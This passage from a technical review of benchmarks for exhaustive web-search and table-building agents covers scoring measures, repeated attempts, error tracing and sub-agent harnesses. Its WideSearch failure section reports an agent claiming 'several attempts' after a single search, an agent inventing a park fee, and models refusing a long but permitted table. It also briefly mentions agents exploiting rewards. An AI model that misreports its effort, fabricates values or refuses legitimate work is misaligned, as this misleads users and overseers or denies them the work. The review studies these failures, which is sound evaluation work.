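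Stronger models gained more from the review. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 35% of the rejected cells it reviewed from GPT-5.5 and 9% of those from K-EXAONE, one of the weakest models, so over a third of GPT-5.5's apparent errors in these columns were probably differences in wording. Jeong concludes that strict matching slightly understates the gap between strong and weak models. The review covered only rejected cells, so it doesn't show how often the rules accepted a wrong value.

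Model judges can also be too strict. *LazyMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports that three experts checked 3,768 judgments on the memory benchmark LoCoMo. They found that the judge was wrong 294 times, and 293 of those errors were correct answers marked wrong. Averaging many scores doesn't cancel out such one-sided errors. After the correction, the two versions of LazyMem still ranked below only a reference system that had access to the right evidence.

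Answer matching can also reject correct lists. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines a sample of failures from five benchmarks and finds that 15.3% were wrong verdicts, caused by either the scoring or a broken task. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, answer matching rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of the sampled failures. In one case, it rejected a correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. Because the audit covered only failures, it could not detect undeserved passes.

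DeepSearchQA leaves even more to the judge, because agents can answer in ordinary prose. The judge receives the prompt, the answer key and the response, marks whether each item in the key appears in the response, and lists any extra answers. It can wrongly grade a padded list as "fully correct" if it misses an extra answer, or a complete list as partial if it doesn't recognize an alternative name. Gupta and colleagues publish the judge's instructions but don't report how often it agrees with people.

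### Why so few tables are perfect

Whole-task success is much lower than F1 partly because of simple arithmetic. If each cell had an independent probability $p$ of being right, the probability of a perfect table with $n$ cells would be

$$p^n$$

The next table applies this to the average number of cells in Ko-WideSearch (excluding those that identify the rows) and in the English and Chinese halves of WideSearch.

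| Cells in the table | 99.9% of cells right | 99.5% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (Korean) | 93.8% | 72.6% | 52.6% |
| 939 (English) | 39.1% | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| 2,001 (Chinese) | 13.5% | 0.004% | less than 0.001% |

To complete half of the 939-cell tables, an agent would need to get about 99.93% of the cells right. At 99.5% accuracy, it would complete about 1% of them. A few huge tables raise the averages, though. In the English half of WideSearch, 77 of the 100 tables have between 100 and 1,000 cells. At the same 99.5% accuracy, an agent would complete 22% of 300-cell tables.

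Real errors are not independent, as GPT-5.5's results on the Korean tables suggested. As a single agent, o3 had a cell F1 of 52.6%. If each cell had an independent 52.6% chance of being right, o3 would almost never complete a table with even 20 cells, but it completed 4.5% of the tables. These figures would fit, for example, if 4.5% of the tables were perfect and the rest had an average cell F1 of about 50%.

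Errors also cluster within rows. The median WideSearch table has six columns, according to Jeong. If each cell independently had a 52.6% chance of being right, a six-cell row would be entirely right only about 2% of the time, but o3's row F1 was 34.0%. An agent that overlooks an entity loses the whole row, and its accuracy on the rows it does find is much higher than its overall cell score.

Unreadable tables add to the clustering because each one makes hundreds of cells fail at once. The formula therefore shows how hard it is to produce a perfect table, but it cannot be used to predict success from a cell score.

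### Several attempts at the same task

An agent may produce a different table each time it attempts a task, so Wong and colleagues ran each system four times and reported three measures. Avg@4 is the average over the four runs. Pass@4 is the share of tasks for which at least one of the four tables was perfect. Max@4 is the highest F1 from each task's four runs, averaged over all tasks. *Web2BigTable* (2026), which tests a multi-agent system on WideSearch, describes the average as a measure of reliability and the best of four as a measure of best-case capability.

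For whole-task success, o3 had an Avg@4 of 4.5% and a Pass@4 of 9.0%, so it produced 36 perfect tables in 800 runs, all on 18 of the 200 tasks. It succeeded on average in two of its four attempts at each of those 18 tasks, and never on the other 182. If every task had been equally difficult, four independent attempts would have given a Pass@4 of about 17%.

A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for curating databases of fruit-fly research, credits it to τ-bench, an earlier test of agents that use tools. With four attempts per task, o3 could have scored at most 3% on this measure. It produced 36 perfect tables across 18 tasks, with at least one for each, so at most six tasks could have had four. The same 800 runs give a success rate of 9.0% if one success in four attempts is enough, 4.5% if each run is counted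 separately, and at most 3% if all four attempts must succeed.

Wong and colleagues also had Kimi K2 attempt each task up to 128 times. Its best cell F1 score on each task averaged nearly 80%, but it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. They conclude that finding a single fact is not especially hard, but getting everything right at once is. The results fit that explanation, but errors in the answer keys or the matching could also make a perfect score impossible on some tasks, however many times an agent tries.

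Extra attempts helped more on DeepSearchQA. Gupta and colleagues report these results for Google's Gemini Deep Research agent:

| Attempts per prompt | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% |
| 2 | 74.5% |
| 4 | 81.7% |
| 8 | 85.7% |

They present the improvement as a benefit of spending more computation on each prompt. The launch post by Haas and Basu Mallick describes the comparison as pass@8 against pass@1 on only 200 of the 900 prompts. Under pass@8, a prompt counts as a success if any of the eight answers is fully correct.

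A user who runs the agent eight times doesn't get that result, because they have up to eight different lists and no certain way to tell which is complete without the answer key. Choosing one at random would still give a fully correct answer about 67% of the time. The 85.7% is an upper limit for any method that selects one of the eight.

A user could also combine the lists. Suppose three runs each have an independent 80% chance of finding a qualifying item and a 10% chance of including a particular wrong one. Keeping every item found in any list would catch the qualifying item 99.2% of the time but include the wrong one 27.1% of the time. Keeping only items found in at least two lists would lower these figures to 89.6% and 2.8%. Real runs tend to share mistakes, so the benefit would usually be smaller. An evaluator can test any of these methods fairly by applying it before consulting the key.

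### Choosing a measure

Whole-task success is the right measure when a single omission makes the result unusable. A paralegal who must find every opinion that cites a case cannot rely on a list that is 98% complete without knowing which opinions are missing. The measure is also easy to explain, but it gives a table with one error the same score as an empty one. It also does little to distinguish between systems when most of them complete fewer than 10% of the tables.

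Recall matters most when a person will check everything the agent returns, because a reviewer can remove a wrong item but won't see a missing one. Suppose 100 items qualify. One agent returns 95 of them along with 95 wrong items, and another returns 70 with no mistakes. Their F1 scores are 65.5% and 82.4%, so a ranking by F1 favors the second agent. But a user with time to check 190 items would be better off with the first, ending up with 95 correct items instead of 70. Evaluators should report precision alongside recall because it determines how much checking the user has to do.

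F1 is a reasonable way to rank systems when neither kind of error, missing items or including wrong ones, is clearly worse. It gives credit for partial results, and an agent can't raise it much by returning everything it finds. But F1 alone doesn't show which error is more common. On WideSearch, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 had a cell F1 of 57.9%, with a precision of 67.4% and a recall of 55.3%, so missing information was the larger problem.

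On DeepSearchQA, the Gemini Deep Research agent has an F1 of 81.9% but gets only 66.1% of prompts fully correct. Gupta and colleagues call this gap of about 15 points the "Last Mile Problem" and attribute it to missed obscure items and over-retrieval.

The published figures suggest that many of these answers were further from complete than the name implies. About 24% of the agent's responses contained at least one correct item without being fully correct. Their average F1 must have been about 66% to account for the gap. A list with nine of the ten correct items and no wrong ones has an F1 of 94.7%, so many responses must have missed or added much more.

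The two measures can also rank systems differently. GPT-5 got more prompts fully correct than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but had a lower F1, partly because it more often found no correct items. The difference in fully correct responses is within the margin of error, so it is unclear which model produces them more often.

Ko-WideSearch has larger reversals. All the figures below are percentages.

| Model | Readable tables | Row F1 | Whole-task success |
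|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.0 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.1 | 45.9 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.2 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.2 | 33.3 | 5.7 |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 62.7 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

Solar-Open-2-preview got more tables entirely right than GPT-5.4-mini, even though its row F1 was almost nine points lower. Jeong explains that these were a few short tables and that it did very badly on the rest. Unreadable outputs probably contribute too, since Solar-Open-2-preview and GLM-5.1 each failed to return a readable table about a third of the time. Each failure lowers average row F1, but it lowers whole-task success only if the table would otherwise have been perfect.

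Jeong recommends reporting whole-task success as the main result but ranking systems by row F1. Ranking by row F1 is sensible because the benchmark has so few perfect tables. Solar-Open-2-preview completed about 22 and GPT-5.4-mini about 13, so a few lucky or unlucky tasks could change a ranking based on whole-task success. A user might still prefer a system that either succeeds or fails visibly, because a table with a few wrong cells may look fine, while an unreadable one is an obvious failure.

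Overall recall also depends on how the evaluator combines scores across tasks. Suppose an agent finds all 10 rows of one table and 100 of the 500 rows of another. The average of its two recall scores is 60%, but if the evaluator pools the rows first, recall is 110 out of 510, or 21.6%. Averaging by task weights every request equally, while pooling gives larger tables more weight.

### Partial credit for counts

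When the answer is a count, Bertsch and colleagues give partial credit according to the size of the error. If the correct count is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

A numerical answer scores 1 if it is exact, 0.75 if it is off by one, about 0.24 if it is off by five, and about 0.06 if it is off by ten. Labels, dates and user IDs must match exactly.

The score depends on how many items the answer is off by, regardless of the total. A model that counts 30 spam messages when there are 20 scores 0.06, the same as one that counts 1,010 when there are 1,000, even though the first is 50% too high and the second only 1%. This makes sense for testing exact counting, but a business that wants to know roughly how many customers complained would consider an answer within 1% excellent.

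The rule also makes scores fall as inputs get longer, even if the model is just as accurate on each message. An Oolong input of 8,000 tokens holds about 133 text messages. If a model again misclassifies 1% of messages at random, and spam and legitimate messages are equally common, its expected score for counting the spam is about 81% at that length and about 45% at 128,000 tokens. The typical error grows from about one message to four or five, but shrinks as a share of the total. The rule applies only to questions that ask for a number, so it cannot explain the decline on Oolong's other questions.

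A relative tolerance avoids this effect. *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026), which evaluates models on pathology images, accepts a count of cell nuclei if it is within 10% of the reference count or within one nucleus, whichever allows the larger error. An error of 10 is therefore acceptable when the reference count is 1,000 but not when it is 20. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, since for a reference count of 1,000, an answer of 1,100 would pass but 1,101 would fail. The tolerance is also a matter of choice, but the same model comes first at all seven levels the paper tests, from 0% to 30%.

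Neither rule can detect errors that cancel out. A model that misses 12 of the 80 dice rolls in an episode and counts 12 remarks about dice instead gets full credit, although its recall is 85%. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model found the right rolls would have to ask it to list them, then compute precision and recall from the list.

### What to report

A confidence interval should be based on the number of tasks, because cells in the same table tend to succeed or fail together, as do repeated attempts at the same task. According to *FlyAOC*, several influential agent benchmarks, including GAIA, report results without confidence intervals. *FlyAOC* uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. For o3's 4.5% success on WideSearch, the margin would be about 1.4 points either way if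 all 800 runs were treated as independent, but it is 2 to 2.5 points when the 200 tasks are treated as the sample.

A report of results on an exhaustive benchmark should state:

- the version of the tasks and answer key, the number of tasks, and the date of the runs
- the model, the harness, its tools, and the limits on searches, tokens and cost
- whole-task success, precision and recall, and whether each one counts entities, cells or rows
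- whether the averages weight every task equally or every item equally
- the rules for matching, the exact judge model, and how often its decisions agree with those of people
- how many outputs were unreadable, unfinished or refusals, and what score they received
- the number of attempts per task, the average result, and how the evaluator selected an answer if the score does not cover every attempt
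- for counts, the share of exact answers and the typical size of the error, as well as any partial credit
- a confidence interval based on resampling the tasks

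## Finding the stage at which items are lost

A recall of 60% means the agent missed 40% of the qualifying items, but it doesn't show why. The agent may need a better plan if it never searched for an item, or better judgment if it read about the item and rejected it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can draw a random sample of the missing items, confirm that each one qualifies, and trace it through the log of the run.

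| What went wrong | Evidence in the log | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked for the item | No search, rule or sub-task could have returned it | Add the missing search |
| The item never reached the model | A search or rule ran, but no tool result contains the item | Give the model the document |
| The model misjudged the item | The text is in a tool result, but the model rejected or ignored it | Give the model the key passage alone, or supply the correct judgment |
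| The model filled in the details wrongly | The row is there, with a wrong or blank cell | Give the model the page that has the value |
| The item dropped out of the final output | The item is in the agent's notes or files but not in its answer | Have a program build the answer from the notes |

### Following one missing paper

One medical question in MExAS asks for every paper that reports thrombocytopenia, a low platelet count, as a drug reaction. Zhang and colleagues document a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 left out a qualifying paper about a patient with COVID-19.

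Opus had searched for such papers with a keyword rule it wrote for the condition, and the paper matched. Its program then sent a sub-agent, running the weaker model Haiku 5.5, the title, a shortened abstract and the first seven of 18 matching sentences. Those sentences linked the low platelet count to COVID-19. A passage that the sub-agent wasn't sent says that the patient had also taken azithromycin, an antibiotic, and that a drug reaction could not be ruled out. The sub-agent could have opened the full paper but didn't. It scored the paper 0.15, and Opus kept only papers that scored at least 0.4.

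The sub-agent's low score for the paper was reasonable given the text it received, which lacked the sentences that make the paper qualify. An evaluator should therefore track the deciding passage as well as the document. Giving the same sub-agent the full paper would show whether its judgment was also at fault. It might well be, since the paper also states that azithromycin rarely causes this problem.

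In this run, 196 of the 232 answers that Opus missed had passed the keyword screen and then scored below the cutoff. A broader screen could have recovered at most the other 36.

The log may also show that an item appeared in the search results but the agent never opened the page. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) counts this separately, as a selection failure. In one example, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque. The search results included three of the four pages with the evidence, but the agent instead opened a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

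Models also fail to submit correct answers that they have already retrieved. *HybridResearcher* (2026) tested two trained models on questions that require a database query followed by a web search. In 14.4% and 15.0% of their runs, the right answer appeared in the results but never in the model's reasoning. In another 18.1% and 17.8%, the right answer appeared in the reasoning, but the model submitted a different one.

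Those two papers assign each run to a single stage, which works when a task has one answer. In an exhaustive task, the same run can lose some items through poor searching and others through misjudgment, so the evaluator needs to classify each lost item. It also helps to trace some items that the agent got right, because an error in the log did not necessarily cause the failure. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 36.9% of successful runs also contained errors.

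### Removing the search

Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents judge documents when they hardly have to search. For each of the ten tasks, they gave the agents a random sample of 100 documents, half of which qualified. The agents' average F1 scores ranged from 92.9% to 94.0%, 30 to 37 points above their scores on the half-size collections.

That gap exaggerates the difficulty of searching, because high precision is much easier to achieve when half the documents qualify. Suppose an agent accepts 93% of the qualifying documents and 7% of the others. On the 100-document sample, its precision and F1 are both 93%. In a collection of 1,000 documents where 5% qualify, it accepts about 46 of the 50 qualifying documents and 67 of the other 950, so its precision falls to 41% and its F1 to 57%, even though it judges documents just as well.

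Recall is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on how many documents fail to qualify.

| Agent | Recall on 100 documents | Recall on half-size collections | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 93.2% | 62.8% | 30.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0% | 69.6% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 81.9% | 11.5 |

The two GPT agents failed to find many documents that they could have recognized. In the programming task, both identified all 50 rejected programs in the small sample, but GPT-6.1-Sol found only 65.1% of them in the half-size collections, where it relied on the sample tests to choose which programs to examine.

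Opus's figure is harder to interpret because the test may have changed which model read the documents. In the half-size collections, Haiku sub-agents received most of the text of 79% of the documents, while Opus received most of the text of only 1%. With 100 documents, Opus could read everything itself. Some of the 11.5 points may reflect Haiku's weaker judgment, and giving Haiku the same 100 documents would show how much.

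Some documents were hard to judge even without a search. On CaseHOLD, the collection of court passages, all three agents missed a fifth of the wrong summaries in the small sample. Each agent had only one run with 50 qualifying documents per task, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

### Supplying the labels

In Oolong, the whole text is already in the model's input, so Bertsch and colleagues removed the judging step instead by adding the correct label to every short text. A model then only had to select the relevant entries and count or compare them. The four models they tested scored 0.8 to 10.9 points higher with the labels.

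The gains from the labels did not consistently grow with input length, as would be expected if small classification errors were adding up. GPT-5-nano also gained no more than the stronger GPT-5. Classification was therefore not the main obstacle. The remaining failures may include refusals and answers that ran out of tokens, which correct labels would not necessarily prevent.

Lack of Dungeons & Dragons knowledge was not the main obstacle in the transcripts either. When the team supplied the level of each spell or a description of each type of dice roll for questions that might require it, GPT-5's score on single episodes rose by 3.5 points to 62.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 2.6 points to 53.2%.

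A further test could separate selection errors from counting errors. The evaluator would give the model only the relevant entries, with their labels. If its totals were still wrong, the model would be miscounting, but if they were now right, it would have been choosing the wrong entries before.

### Four failures on WideSearch

With web tables, an agent can also find the right row but lose its details. Wong and colleagues illustrate four types of failure on WideSearch with runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

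In the first, the agent does not split the request into all its parts. In the task on the top five universities in five subject areas, the agent searched for the subject rankings and found the universities, but it never searched for their overall rankings, websites, application deadlines or fees.

In another task, the agent gave up after one failed search. It had to list the World Bank's figures for annual GDP growth in every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024. Its search was broad, and the only page it opened had figures for the region as a whole. It then apologized that it could not find the data "after several attempts", although the log lists only one search. An evaluator should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of its effort.

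The agent misused evidence when it looked up the minimum grade point average for Harvard's civil engineering program. The search returned a requirement of 3.0 out of 4.0 from the University of Houston's website, and the agent entered it for Harvard.

Finally, the agent invented a value. When asked for the entrance fees of US national parks in June 2025, it found nothing and incorrectly entered $15 for the Everglades.

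The Harvard and Everglades errors look the same in the finished table but need different remedies. Requiring a source for every value would expose the Everglades error. The Harvard figure has a source, so someone would have to notice that it belongs to another university.

Wong and colleagues do not report how often each type occurs. They also list simpler failures, such as faulty tool calls and malformed tables. Some models declined to answer because they considered the table too long for one response.

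### Sorting tasks by their first failure

For ten models, Jeong sorts every Ko-WideSearch task into one of four groups and reports the number in each. The groups are no readable table, a substantially wrong set of rows, a mostly correct set of rows with an error somewhere in the table, and a completely correct table.

Claude Opus 4.7 got the set substantially wrong on 18% of the tasks, got it mostly right but made some other error on 66%, and completed 16%. The stronger models got the set mostly right but at least one cell wrong on 56% to 66% of tasks. The weaker GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat more often failed earlier, getting the set wrong on 46% to 52% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no readable table on 24% of tasks.

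A set counts as "mostly correct" with a membership F1 of only 0.9, so an agent could omit six of the 34 rows in the election task and still pass, with an F1 of $2 \times 28/(28+34) = 0.903$. Some of the failures that Jeong attributes to cells may therefore include missing rows, and others may come from errors in the answer key.

In individual tables, some cell errors are blanks and others are wrong values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed all eight of Korea's metropolitan cities but left every population and six of the mayors blank, so its row F1 was zero. Solar-Open-2-preview found all 16 districts in another task but gave wrong populations for 14 of them. A blank suggests that the agent didn't find the value, and it is less dangerous than a plausible wrong number because a user can see the gap.

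Jeong also reran three models to compare types of cell. The models got 58% of dates right but only 49% of free-text entries, which an agent often has to extract from a page and put into its own words.

### Why recall was low on WideSearch

On Ko-WideSearch, the models Jeong reran were about as likely to add a wrong row as to omit a right one. GPT-5.5 had a membership precision of 85% and a recall of 86%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 71% for both. In the 2025 WideSearch results, recall was well below precision. At the cell level, o3 had a precision of 62.8% and a recall of 49.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 63.0% and 48.0%.

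The choice of measure probably explains little of this contrast. If an agent returns about as many rows as the answer key contains and fills in every cell, its cell precision and recall will also be about equal. WideSearch's gap between precision and recall also remains when only fully correct rows count, with o3 scoring 40.1% precision and 32.3% recall.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. Jeong's pipeline favored small sets that agents can enumerate, with a target of 8 to 40 members. WideSearch's tables are much larger, and its results suggest that table size affects the gap between cell precision and recall. All seven models that Wong and colleagues tested as single agents had a wider gap on the Chinese tasks, whose tables average about twice as many cells as the English ones. Kimi K2's gap was 18 points in Chinese and about 9 in English. Each comparison uses the same model, though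 the language and subjects also differ.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that task design affects where runs fail. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) classifies each failed run by the earliest stage at which its error became unrecoverable. Choosing the wrong search direction accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but around 6% on GAIA, where more failures came from putting the answer together.

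Newer models may also be more thorough. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by running o3 on Ko-WideSearch and GPT-5.5 on WideSearch, then comparing membership precision and recall.

### Does more searching help?

Jeong argues that letting an agent search more does not fix the problem of missed items, because the models that searched most did badly. The last column below is an estimate that assumes unreadable tables scored zero.

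| Model | Tool calls per table | Readable tables | Row F1 | Row F1 on readable tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66 | 38.6% | 16.2% | 42% |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 57 | 62.7% | 24.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 98.2% | 53.7% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 99.6% | 52.9% | 53% |

Qwen3.6-35B and Solar-Open-2-preview had low row F1 scores in large part because some of their runs did not return a readable table. Qwen ranked second-lowest of the twenty models, just above GPT-5.4-nano, and Solar ranked seventh from the bottom. In one run, Qwen made 947 tool calls and then answered in prose. If only runs with readable tables were counted, both models would score close to GPT-5.4's overall 41.6%, although those runs may have been on easier tasks.

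Formatting does not explain every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always returned a readable table and made at least 30 tool calls on 91% of tasks, but its row F1 was 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 made that many calls on only 40% of tasks and scored nine points higher.

Even so, a comparison between models can't show how more searching would affect any one of them, because the models also differ in how well they choose searches, read pages and keep track of results. A weak model may search more because it is failing. Comparing costs has a similar problem, since cost depends on each company's prices as well as on how much the agent does.

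The effect can reverse within a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, completed more WideSearch tables when OpenRouter gave it a larger search budget. A good test would keep the model and harness fixed, randomly assign small and large budgets to the same tasks, and trace the items that the larger budget recovers.

More searching can directly recover only items that the agent never looked for or that never reached the model. On the full NLI collection, GPT-6.1-Sol had seen almost none of the contradictions it missed, so looking at more documents could have helped. Opus 5.5 missed 2,359 answers in its run, but its sub-agents had received most of the text of 2,345 of them, so another search would mostly have returned the same text. The sub-agents had judged 1,743 of the missed statements to be neither supported nor contradicted, and the other 616 to be supported. One was the statement that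 a photographer's arms are full of groceries, paired with a passage in which the photographer is taking a picture of a building.

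## Dividing the search among parallel sub-agents

An agent that compiles the concert table alone has to fit its plan, the pages it reads and its unfinished rows into one context window. A harness with sub-agents spreads this work over several windows:

1. A lead agent splits the request into parts, such as one for each tour, and writes instructions for each part.
2. The harness starts a sub-agent for each part. The sub-agents work at the same time, and each begins with little more than its instructions.
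3. Each sub-agent returns its findings. The pages it read stay out of the lead agent's context.
4. The lead agent merges the findings and removes duplicates. It then starts more sub-agents if something is missing, or writes the final table.

Dividing the search can prevent losses from a crowded context, because the sub-agent working on one tour never has to store pages about the others. It can also reduce early stopping, because each sub-agent has a smaller job to finish and a lead agent with results for five of six tours can tell that one is missing.

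If the lead agent omits a tour when it divides a search for concerts, no sub-agent will look for it. If the parts overlap, sub-agents can list the same concert under different names. They can also apply different standards, so one might include a canceled concert that another would leave out.

### The same models with and without sub-agents

Wong and colleagues ran each of their seven WideSearch models in a second harness, which added a tool for starting sub-agents. The lead agent could still search and open pages itself, and it decided how to split the task. The table gives averages over four runs.

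| Model | Cell F1 alone (%) | Cell F1 with sub-agents (%) | Success alone (%) | Success with sub-agents (%) | Searches alone | Searches with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0 | 57.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
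| Doubao-Seed-1.6, non-thinking | 49.0 | 52.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 48.3 | 54.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 22.1 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 11.8 |

Cell F1 rose by 3.0 to 6.8 points across the seven models, and row F1 also rose for each of them. The effect on whole-task success is less certain because perfect tables were rare. Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 18 perfect tables in 800 runs to 29. Doubao's thinking model gained 6.3 points of cell F1 but went from about 21 perfect tables to 20.

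The models also did far more work with sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 4 ran more than three times as many searches and opened 11.6 pages per task instead of 3.4. Working alone, it stopped after about eight searches even though the tables average well over a thousand cells, so sub-agents may have helped mainly by keeping it from stopping so early.

Four runs of Claude Sonnet 4 without sub-agents would take about 33 searches, slightly more than one run with them. The best of the four tables averaged a cell F1 of 66.7%, compared with 62.2% for a typical run with sub-agents. The other six models show the same pattern. The comparison is unfair because picking the best table requires the answer key. Wong and colleagues did not test merging the four tables without it.

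Extra searches only partly explain the gains. DeepSeek-R1 quadrupled its searches but gained the least, while o3 only doubled its searches and gained 4.7 points. How well a model splits the task and uses the results probably matters too.

*InfoSeeker* (2026) reports a much larger gain on the 100 English tasks. In its system, GPT-5.1 plans and coordinates while the cheaper GPT-5-mini does most of the searching. The system completed 12.5% of the tables and reached a cell F1 of 75.2%, compared with 6.0% and 35.7% for GPT-5.1 working alone with the same tools.

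That control is surprisingly weak. Its cell F1 is lower than that of all seven models in the table above, even though it completed more tables than any of them. This may be because GPT-5.1 often failed to return a usable table, in which case part of the gain came from finishing the task. The comparison also controls for tools but not for the number of tokens, and GPT-5-mini used more than 80% of the system's tokens.

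### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot calls its version an agent swarm. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the lead agent can start up to 100 sub-agents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls in total. On WideSearch, the swarm raised the model's cell F1 from about 73% to 79%. Moonshot has since released *Kimi K3*, but the older model has the more useful published comparison.

Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents' model fixed. Early in training, the reward included a bonus for starting sub-agents, because a lead agent can easily fall into doing all the work itself. A second bonus, for sub-agents that finished their work, discouraged the lead agent from starting them needlessly. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on.

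The training limited what Moonshot calls critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

In each stage $t$, this measure adds the lead agent's steps to those of the sub-agent that takes the most steps. If the lead agent takes one step and starts ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each, the stage has 21 critical steps but 201 steps in total. The measure therefore tracks how long a user waits rather than how much computation the user pays for. The swarm could cost more to run even if it cuts execution time by up to 4.5 times, as Moonshot claims.

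A comparison on BrowseComp, where each question has one answer, helps show how much of the swarm's benefit comes from avoiding a crowded context. *Kimi K2.5* reports scores of 60.6% for a single agent, 74.9% for a single agent with context management, which keeps its window from filling up, and 78.4% for the swarm. Context management alone therefore achieved about four-fifths of the swarm's gain. Moonshot lists no single-agent score with context management for WideSearch, where the work is easier to divide and the result might differ.

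### Training the lead agent and sub-agents together

In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it as both the lead agent and the sub-agents at once. The lead agent can't fill its context with web pages because its only tool starts sub-agents. It can start up to ten at a time and waits for all of them to finish before its next turn. The sub-agents can search and read pages but can't start sub-agents of their own.

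The reward $R_i$ for each attempt $i$ depends mainly on how well the final answer matches the key. Training compares it with the rewards for other attempts at the same task:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Every agent in an attempt gets the same value of $\hat{A}_i$, so a sub-agent that did its part perfectly is penalized if the lead agent ruined the table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they avoided more detailed rewards because the agents might learn to exploit them. They also average over the agents in each attempt so that attempts with many sub-agents do not dominate training.

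This training needed far more table tasks than existing benchmarks could supply, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro create 20,000. Gemini took topics from an existing set of questions about Wikipedia tables, wrote requests for tables of 10 to 50 rows, and answered each request twice. The team discarded a task if the two answers agreed on less than 90% of their cells or if the table had fewer than three rows. Because Gemini wrote both answers, this check would miss rows that it tends to leave out. Half of the final training data came from these tasks and half from ordinary question answering.

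The team trained a single-agent version on the same data with the same tools, to separate the effect of training from the effect of using sub-agents. The table gives average WideSearch scores as percentages.

| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone, untrained | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B alone, trained | 28.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with sub-agents, untrained | 31.2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
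| Qwen3-4B with sub-agents, trained | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone (671 billion parameters) | 41.3 | 20.7 | 0.4 |

Sub-agents added 11.1 points of cell F1 without the training and 11.9 with it. The training added 8.0 points to the single agent and 8.8 to the system with sub-agents. The two benefits were roughly additive, which gives little support to the idea that a system must learn to use sub-agents before they help. The trained system nearly matched a model about 170 times its size in cell F1 but was further behind in row F1. The success rates of 0.3% and 0.4% correspond to about two and three perfect tables in 800 runs.

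When Xu and colleagues used the trained model in only one of the two roles, cell F1 rose by a similar amount in either case. Using it for the sub-agents raised row F1 and whole-task success more, probably because the sub-agents look up the details that make a row correct.

Another experiment compared adding sub-agents with giving a single agent more turns. The untrained model working alone improved with more turns at first, then leveled off, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its limited context window. They then fixed the number of turns and added sub-agents. The untrained system improved for a while but got worse at ten sub-agents, perhaps because the lead agent couldn't reconcile so many conflicting reports. The trained system kept improving up to ten, where it reached 40.0%, so training seems to help a lead agent use its sub-agents at that scale.

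The experiment does not compare the two approaches with equal compute, because each added sub-agent runs a series of searches, while an added turn is only one step. During training, the full system could use up to 2,000 sub-agent turns per task (ten rounds of ten sub-agents with 20 turns each), while the single-agent version had at most 50. The test of additional turns also used only the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether a trained single agent would have leveled off at the same point.

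### Reading a fixed collection in parts

In a fixed collection, a lead agent can divide the documents among sub-agents and check that it assigned every one. Claude Opus 5.5 used sub-agents in 99 of the 100 half-size runs that Zhang and colleagues tested, with a median of 56.5 sub-agents per run.

In its run on all 290,956 documents of the contradiction task, Opus wrote a program that split them into 179 parts of 771 to 1,696 documents. It gave each part to a separate Haiku 5.5 sub-agent. The sub-agents all had the same instructions, which were to label each statement as contradicted, supported or neither, add a question mark if unsure, and judge the text themselves instead of writing rules. Opus tried the instructions on one part before starting the other 178 sub-agents. It then merged the label files and confirmed that every document had exactly one label.

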